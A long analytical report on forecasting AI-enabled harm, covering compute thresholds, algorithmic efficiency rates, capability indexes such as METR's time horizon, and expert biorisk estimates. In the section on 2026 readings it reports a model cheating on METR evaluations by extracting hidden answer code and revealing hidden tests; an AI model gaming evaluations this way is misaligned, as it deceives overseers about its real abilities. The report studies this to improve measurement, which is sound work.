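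Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, can cut the compute requirement much further while keeping much of the large model's ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model. That works for estimating who could afford a dangerous model, as long as a large model is available to imitate. Estimates of when the danger will first appear should also include the large model's compute, since somebody has to train it first.

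Reinforcement learning has become another large source of gains. The model attempts problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Early "reasoning" models learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this improved their results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the training total, but companies publish too little about it for outsiders to establish a trend.

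Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, and training compute doesn't include this. The same model, with the same training FLOP count, could show very different abilities depending on whether a user gives it a few seconds or several hours to work on a problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore argues that any measure of performance should include the compute a model uses when it runs, called inference compute. That would make the index more accurate but harder to determine in advance, because users decide how much inference compute to use after the developer has finished training.

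These changes can put models in the wrong order when they are ranked by training compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. An index of training compute would therefore make GPT-5 appear less dangerous than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is more capable.

### How fast the requirement falls

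Estimates of this drift range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of about 60. They differ partly because of noise and partly because the researchers measured different things.

The lowest figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. They counted only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, so their estimate leaves out gains from post-training. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

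*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one capability scale and fits a statistical model to the scores, the compute and the release dates. Epoch AI reports the main result as a sixfold fall each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability, with intervals that reach from 2 to 50 depending on the model family. The estimate includes some gains from post-training. It assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false, and a critic has argued that the true rate could be much slower or faster.

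The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives nearly 60-fold. Both figures cover models from 2023 to 2025 and include post-training and distillation.

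Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. Each rate gives a different requirement three years from now, and a different date at which the capability would slip below 10^25 FLOP:

| Fall in required compute | Requirement after three years | Time until it drops below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times a year | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 months |
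| 16 times a year | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 months |
| 60 times a year | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 months |

After three years, the highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 8,000. The last row is hard to believe because it implies that today's frontier abilities could come from a training run one-fifteenth the size of the one behind Qwen1.5-0.5B, the weakest model in the persuasion study. MIRI doesn't expect the fastest rate to continue either. Its overall guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

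Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its method was unreliable. Its estimates of yearly progress at individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to nearly 30,000×, and one critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average. Removing both lowered the average only to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew that point. He still thought the benchmarks exaggerated real progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on them. But he himself forecast that the training compute needed to reach one level of the index would fall roughly thirteenfold in a year.

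Comparing just two models can produce almost any rate of improvement in training efficiency. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that gain monthly for a year gives a factor of more than 200 million. Epoch AI's review cites this figure as an absurdity and estimates a 10-fold gain per year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

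All of these estimates treat the drift as a function of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of it depends on scale instead. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of over 20,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so that total is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

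If the pattern holds, no single factor converts one year's FLOP into another's, because the factor would be large for huge training runs and small for modest ones. Someone trying to reproduce a dangerous model with little compute would gain less from these inventions than the headline rates imply, and progress at the frontier would slow if companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs. Better data and distillation, which the experiments didn't test, could still help small developers.

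The right rate for a harm projection depends on the question. An analyst estimating how soon a small criminal group could train a model as dangerous as today's best should use a catch-up rate, though it is very uncertain. Catch-up rates are a poor guide to when the leading company will develop a model with a new dangerous capability, because that company has no stronger model to imitate.

### The missing figures at the frontier

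Indexing risk by training compute also requires knowing how much compute each model used. Anyone can work this out for open models from the size of the model and the amount of data, but outsiders have to guess for closed models. Hackenburg and colleagues got their figure for GPT-4.5 by multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders said. Errors in such guesses may be one reason they found no clear slope among companies' own models.

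MIRI's analysis left out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because there was no good estimate of its training compute. Dependable public figures also seem to be missing for the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the recent persuasion experiments used. Their developers may know the figures, although *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies do not always disclose or even track the exact amount. Until developers publish them, outsiders can state a projection in FLOP but cannot tell whether the best models have reached the projected level.

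### Compute as a measure and compute as a filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She pointed out that none of the laws that single out models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP explained why that number was chosen. Toxic text and leaks of private data get worse with scale, but this happens in models far below either threshold. The thresholds therefore rest on a belief that some new danger will appear higher up, and Hooker argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

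Hooker also gave examples of small models beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. These examples partly show that parameter counts are a poor index, but nobody needs to use them as one. They are weaker evidence against training compute, because a small model trained on enough data can use a great deal of compute. By Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, Llama-3 8B used almost as much training compute as Qwen1.5-32B, which is four times its size. Hooker's argument about inference compute is stronger, because no count of training operations includes the compute a model uses at inference.

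Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect guide to risk, but propose using it as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely. Evaluators would then test those models and use the results to decide what to do. Such a filter can work without an accurate estimate of how quickly risk rises with compute, as long as it catches most of the dangerous models without catching too many harmless ones to test. Developers must also be able to apply it before training starts, which they can do with compute.

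The persuasion results are compatible with both positions. Scale raised persuasiveness when the researchers held post-training constant, so it is reasonable to test the largest models first. But a compute threshold set just below GPT-4o would have missed the modified Llama 3.1 8B that matched its persuasiveness. A needless test takes some of a company's time and money, while a missed model could do far more damage, and drift makes misses more common every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that, for extremely dangerous models, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improve. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train such a model, no compute threshold would work.

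Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A percentile would keep the number of models under scrutiny manageable. But if regulators applied it to compute, the threshold would rise as companies trained larger models, even though the compute needed for any particular danger was falling. Regulators have to raise a compute threshold over time if they want to examine only the newest and most powerful systems, but lower it if they want to catch every model with a given dangerous ability.

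## What can serve as a measure of capability?

A capability index measures what a model can do, so the meaning of a score doesn't change when developers get the same ability from less compute. But ability has no natural unit, so researchers must construct one. To support a harm curve, an index should be able to score models more capable than today's best, keep the same meaning from year to year, be measurable before a model's release, and relate closely to a particular harm. None of the main indexes in use in 2026 fully meets all four requirements.

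### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, recognising which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, working out from examples how to convert data between two formats and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

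To time the tasks, METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts only, and used researchers' estimates for tasks without usable human times. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the lengths of 29% of these tasks are experts' estimates.

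Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours then has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, and should succeed at one in five ten-hour tasks.

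The success rate to use for a harm curve depends on the consequences of failure. A criminal who can try again unnoticed may need only a low success rate, while someone whose first mistake alerts the police needs a high one. Retrying helps less than the success rate alone would imply, though, because a model's attempts at the same task are far from independent. If they were independent, ten attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 89% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

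An hour of time horizon means work that would take a capable newcomer an hour, such as a contractor who has never seen the project, not an hour of the AI working. When METR timed people fixing problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. Two hours of a contractor's work could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst plotting harm against the horizon would need to allow for this flat stretch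 in difficulty.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index drops the human stopwatch and combines many benchmarks instead. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. If enough other students sat both papers, their results show which was harder. The analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted them to the equation

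score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and the score is 50% when C equals D. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores.

The equation fixes only the differences between models, so the researchers had to choose a zero point and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should therefore score 50% on WinoGrande, a model at 1 should score 73%, and a model at 2 should score 88%. On benchmarks with other slopes, one unit of capability adds a different number of percentage points.

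Few people have any intuition for such a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests thinking in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65). It also suggests converting capability into time horizons, since the two are closely related. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. The conversion gives roughly 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, somewhat above METR's direct measurement. The published Epoch Capabilities Index uses the paper's method with newer data and rescaled numbers.

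The two indexes may be more alike than their units suggest. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a general ability score from METR's tasks and rescaled it. The rescaled score was almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizon estimates were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of human time.

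The index does not saturate as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks. However, the newest benchmarks are the least certain part of the scale, because few models score well on them and the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new questions.

A single number also hides models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A separate analysis of much the same data found a second dimension after general ability, which its author called "Claudiness" and which combines strength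 in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

Two models with the same index score can therefore pose different risks. Suppose both score 2.5 overall, but one is unusually good at finding flaws in software and the other at interpreting photographs of laboratory equipment. Harm curves for cybercrime and biological weapons based on the general index would each give the two models the same expected damage, and would be wrong about both.

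### Single-domain benchmarks and verbal levels

A benchmark limited to one field would distinguish those two models. Analysts can use hacking tasks for cybercrime and questions about practical virology for biological weapons. The unit is usually the percentage of tasks solved, which is easy to understand but uneven, because the last ten tasks are often much harder than the first ten.

Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and each covers only a small range of ability, so a narrow benchmark doesn't give analysts a long, stable record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares how well its combined index and single benchmarks predict time horizons. The index accounted for 85% of the variation between models, while the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than assuming that every model had the average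 horizon, even though it and METR's suite both test software skills. These comparisons rest on few models, but they suggest that extrapolating from one test is risky.

A scale can also use named levels instead of scores. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a "Competent" system as one that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" systems reach the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" systems reach the 99th, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The levels apply separately to narrow and general systems, so a program that predicts protein structures can be Superhuman while a chatbot is still at the lowest level, "Emerging". The scale doesn't show whether the step from Competent to Expert is larger than the step from Expert to Virtuoso. The paper also leaves the choice of tests open, so two careful assessors could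 place the same model at different levels.

| Index | Room above the best models | Comparable over time | Measurable before release | Relation to a particular harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Depends on METR adding longer tasks | Partly, since a new task suite changes old estimates | Yes, if the developer gives access | Weak, because most tasks are ordinary software work |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes, while harder benchmarks keep appearing | Yes, though new data can shift old scores | Yes, if someone runs enough benchmarks | Weak |
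| Single-domain benchmark | Often only for a short time | Until it saturates or its tasks change | Yes | Can be close |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, up to "Superhuman" | The definitions are stable, but assessors' judgements may not be | Only by judgement, without agreed tests | Weak, unless assessors apply it to one dangerous field |

Often only the developer can measure a model's capability before release. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic has its own index of benchmarks and that from August to October 2026 it let METR see results for unreleased models. Using that index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of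 the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress.

### Conflicting readings in 2026

METR began to run out of hard tasks as models improved. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, noted that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that contained the best 2025 models' horizons. One or two extra successes could therefore move a model's horizon noticeably, and a developer could train its models on similar tasks. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its curve fitting that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less. By May, METR warned on its tracker that measurements above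 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) published three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
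|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. An analyst with a threshold on the time-horizon scale would still have needed a reliable figure. Kwa and colleagues had singled out a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because they couldn't rule out that such a system could cause catastrophic harm. Sol's horizon was far below that level under one rule and far above it under another.

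How best to treat cheating may depend on which harm is being projected. A model that breaks into a test's hidden files hasn't done the engineering task, so a harm curve for automated AI research should probably count the attempt as a failure. But the model has shown some skill at exploiting software, which is relevant to a harm curve for cybercrime.

Scores also depend on the prompt and on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the prompts and harnesses used in testing often differ from those in real products, so a score may not show what users can achieve. A projection of harm has to allow for the best setup available, because a determined user will look for it.

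METR published new measurements in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that METR's scale again extends somewhat beyond what current models can do.

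New tasks can make it harder to compare models with earlier ones. When METR moved to its 228-task suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way for longer tasks. A jump from one week to one month might be as easy as the jump from 3 minutes to 30, or much harder.

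### From benchmark scores to harm

Even an accurate index may measure the wrong kind of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

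In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the difference between tests and real work is growing. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and finds much shorter horizons in real research. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This conflicts with the similar rates of improvement that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025, but the two comparisons use different tasks and models.

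Harmful tasks may differ in how quickly and clearly they show whether an attempt worked. An intruder can usually tell whether a stolen password works, so an AI can try, fail and adjust, much as it does on METR's tasks. Someone growing a dangerous virus may wait days for an ambiguous result. So if AI performs worse at office work than on benchmarks, that doesn't justify lowering capability estimates by the same amount for every harm.

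Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that evaluators should test people working with a model, because a score for the model alone doesn't show how much more harm a user could do. They propose an uplift ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If 10% of participants complete a task with ordinary tools and 30% complete it with AI added, U, the ratio of the two success rates, is 3. Researchers would use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks and also test the AI working alone to see how much the person contributes. U needs to be reported with the baseline success rate, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5 but imply very different numbers of successful attackers.

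Large experiments of this kind can take months, during which developers release new models. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest estimating uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is a weight fitted to past experiments. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift from cheap tests, and run human trials as spot checks or when the estimate is worryingly high. The weights would also show which benchmarks predict a particular harm and which merely rise at the same time.

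The approach needs comparable experiments on many models, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies had too few participants, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods. It also fails when nobody can do the task unaided, because U is then infinite and can't be included in a regression. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny, since the model has given a dangerous ability to someone who had none.

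## How do experts estimate biological risk at a given capability level?

No terrorist has yet deliberately caused an epidemic, so researchers have no attack data from which to build a harm curve for biological weapons and rely on expert judgement instead. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if large language models (LLMs) gained each of thirteen capabilities.

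The median expert put the risk for the year at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

The virology test worried the superforecasters less. Their median rose only from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post that draws on the survey. They reacted more strongly to a scenario in which AI gives non-experts practical help with several stages of an attack at once. That scenario produced the highest medians in the survey, 3% for superforecasters and 2.3% for experts. The two groups may therefore disagree more about how much a test score reveals than about how dangerous a practical ability would be.

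Williams and colleagues also asked experts how much safeguards could reduce the risk. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies had also taken measures such as protecting their models against jailbreaks and keeping the weights of frontier models private, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

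### A threshold crossed years early

Most participants in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. AI had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

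This mistake about timing affects the dated forecast and the conditional one differently. Consider a forecaster who shares the median expert's numbers. Her 0.3% for 2028 is a weighted average of two risks:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q

A forecaster might put the risk for 2028 at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists in time. If she puts the risk without a match at 0.2%, she must think AI has about an 8% chance of matching them in time. Even if she put the risk without a match at zero, that chance could not exceed 20%. When she learns that o3 has matched the virologists, her overall forecast rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. Her conditional forecast stays the same, because she has learned only that its condition holds.

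Forecasters don't seem to have raised their estimates to 1.5% after the o3 result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a second panel for the Forecasting Research Institute, after the institute had published that result. The panel's 77 members gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028, the same as the first panel. The comparison is imperfect because the panels had different members, and some in the second may not have known about o3. But if 1.5% were a reliable estimate of the risk once AI passes the virology test, the second panel should have given a higher number.

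One explanation is that experts in the first survey who expected the capability in the 2030s, but had to assume it would arrive by early 2026, probably also assumed that AI would be advancing very fast in general. When o3 actually passed the test, little else in the world had changed since the month before.

Participants estimated the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if models achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026, so 1.5% is the risk about two years after the capability appears. o3 matched the virologists roughly a year before the assumed date, which gives other developers longer to copy its abilities and defenders longer to prepare. Williams and colleagues therefore estimated r(x, t), in the notation of the harm curve, for a single year. Their estimate applies to other years only if differences in the time for copying and preparation have little effect on the risk.

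### Learning about a capability and causing it

"The risk if AI passes the test" can be read evidentially, as the risk a forecaster should expect on learning that AI has passed, or causally, as the risk that would result from giving AI this ability and changing nothing else.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI is advancing fast, in which case the annual risk of an epidemic is 1%, and an 80% chance that it is advancing slowly, in which case the risk is 0.2%. Her overall estimate is 0.36%. She thinks models will pass a virology test with 90% probability if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, but she also believes that the skills in the test are useless to a terrorist. If models pass, her probability of fast progress rises from 20% to 69%, and her estimate of the risk roughly doubles to 0.75%. The estimate rises only because passing is evidence of fast progress, so on her assumptions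 a company would not reduce the risk by removing these skills from its model.

Real virology skills are presumably of some use to an attacker, so the experts' increase from 0.3% to 1.5% probably reflects both that extra help and what the scenario implies about AI in general. The survey results don't show how much each contributes. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the scenarios as ones in which LLMs "meet certain performance evaluations". One respondent could treat this as evidence about AI in general, while another could consider only the extra help for an attacker. They could agree about every fact and still give different numbers, and the median would combine answers to two different questions.

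The influenza question is closer to a causal one because it told participants to assume that AI "had enabled" a proportion of non-experts to make the virus, which makes AI the cause of the new ability. Some ambiguity remains, since AI that could teach half of all novices to do this could surely do much else.

The same ambiguity affects the estimate for safeguards. Governments want to know how much risk a screening law would remove, which is a causal question. But a country that has passed such a law may also be more careful in other ways, and respondents who took this into account would overestimate the law's effect. The country may also have passed the law after a frightening incident, and respondents who thought of that would underestimate the effect.

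The right reading depends on the decision. A health ministry planning for 2028 should use everything that a test result implies, including what it suggests about untested abilities. A company deciding whether to remove a skill from its model needs the causal estimate, which should account for what users could get from rival models anyway. A survey could separate the two readings by asking respondents to estimate the risk twice, first after learning the test result, and then on the assumption that developers had removed this one ability from every model and left its other abilities unchanged.

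### Righetti's six-parameter model

A model that shows how each capability would lead to harm is easier to read causally. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built one at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. For each group of potential attackers he multiplies five quantities, and then he adds up the groups:

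annual probability of an epidemic = sum of (A × L × O × R × E)

A is the number of people in a group, and L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory. O is the share of those people who could also carry out an attack without being stopped, and R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti uses three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others.

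He then asks what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. AI would cross the first if a trial found that it raised the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. It would cross the second if, in another trial, graduates with AI wrote attack plans that a panel of security judges scored at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

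Crossing the thresholds raises L for graduates from 1% to 11%. Righetti also doubles it for people with doctorates, since AI that can teach graduates would probably help experts too. AI would improve people's plans, but the people newly able to make a virus would be less talented than those who could already do it. He expects these two effects to cancel out, so he leaves O unchanged. He doubles R for the two less expert groups because people who know that AI improves their chances may be more willing to try.

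Righetti got his results by drawing parameter values at random from their ranges 100,000 times, so multiplying his central values will not give exactly the same answers. The table gives his estimates and the medians from eleven reviewers, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Before the thresholds | After both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
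| Epidemic probability per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Epidemic probability per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The intervals are so wide that the upper end of the first column, 1.4%, is above the central estimate in the second. The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either probability, though, because most of the uncertainty affects both columns. For instance, if far more people want to start an epidemic than Righetti thinks, both probabilities are too low by a similar factor. Someone deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost still needs the probabilities themselves. Both are risks per year, so the total risk grows for as long as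 the capability is available.

Willingness matters almost as much as ability. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to one person in a million. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000 a year. No test measures whether an AI model makes terrorism more attractive, so a harm curve based on test scores alone could miss a large part of the increase in expected deaths.

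At a third threshold, AI also helps to discover new viruses. The annual probability of an epidemic then rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to about 52,000. Surveys that count every epidemic above 100,000 deaths as the same event would miss most of this difference.

The reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers, so their rough agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Their answers varied widely, and some of their ranges did not overlap. For his own estimate of E, Righetti also had the earlier, larger survey's answers on whether any virus design capable of starting an epidemic exists. Those answers clustered at two extremes, so he gave them little weight and relied largely on private conversations with experts, which readers cannot check.

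In the full report of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti estimates a rise from 0.15% to about 1%, while the reviewers' medians rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The web summary presents the reviewers' medians as Righetti's own conclusion.

Righetti's baseline of 0.15% and the experts' 0.3% in the earlier survey measure different risks. Righetti's covers epidemics that are caused by someone acting alone and kill more than 10,000 people, while the survey's covers epidemics that kill more than 100,000, whoever causes them. His model also leaves out some of what a forecaster would infer from an AI system crossing the thresholds. He notes that the same abilities could help better-resourced groups, and could be a warning that later systems will enable worse attacks.

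### A trial with 153 novices

Righetti's first threshold depends on what people can do in a laboratory with AI's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on that question. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

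Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

From the first day, the participants could use o3, the same model that had matched the top virology team. AI had crossed the threshold on the test, but the trial did not show that it had crossed the practical one. Anthropic points out that the scientists who set the human standard on the virology test answered questions in their own specialities, which makes AI's scores more impressive. But it also cautions that judging the risk takes more than a question-and-answer test.

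Sceptics had long expected such a gap. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence at the time did not support the popular fears, and recommended studying the whole chain of steps in an attack, including access to materials, skills and facilities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* warns that existing evaluations arguably miss the physical obstacles behind sceptics' doubts. The trial tested one of those obstacles, hands-on skill, but not access to materials or an equipped laboratory, which the researchers supplied.

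The result is still weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the 6.6% success rate without AI by 2.62 gives about 17%, so the interval does not quite rule out an increase of 10 percentage points, the size of Righetti's first threshold. His threshold also requires a longer and more complete test, so a clear result in this trial would not have settled whether AI had crossed it.

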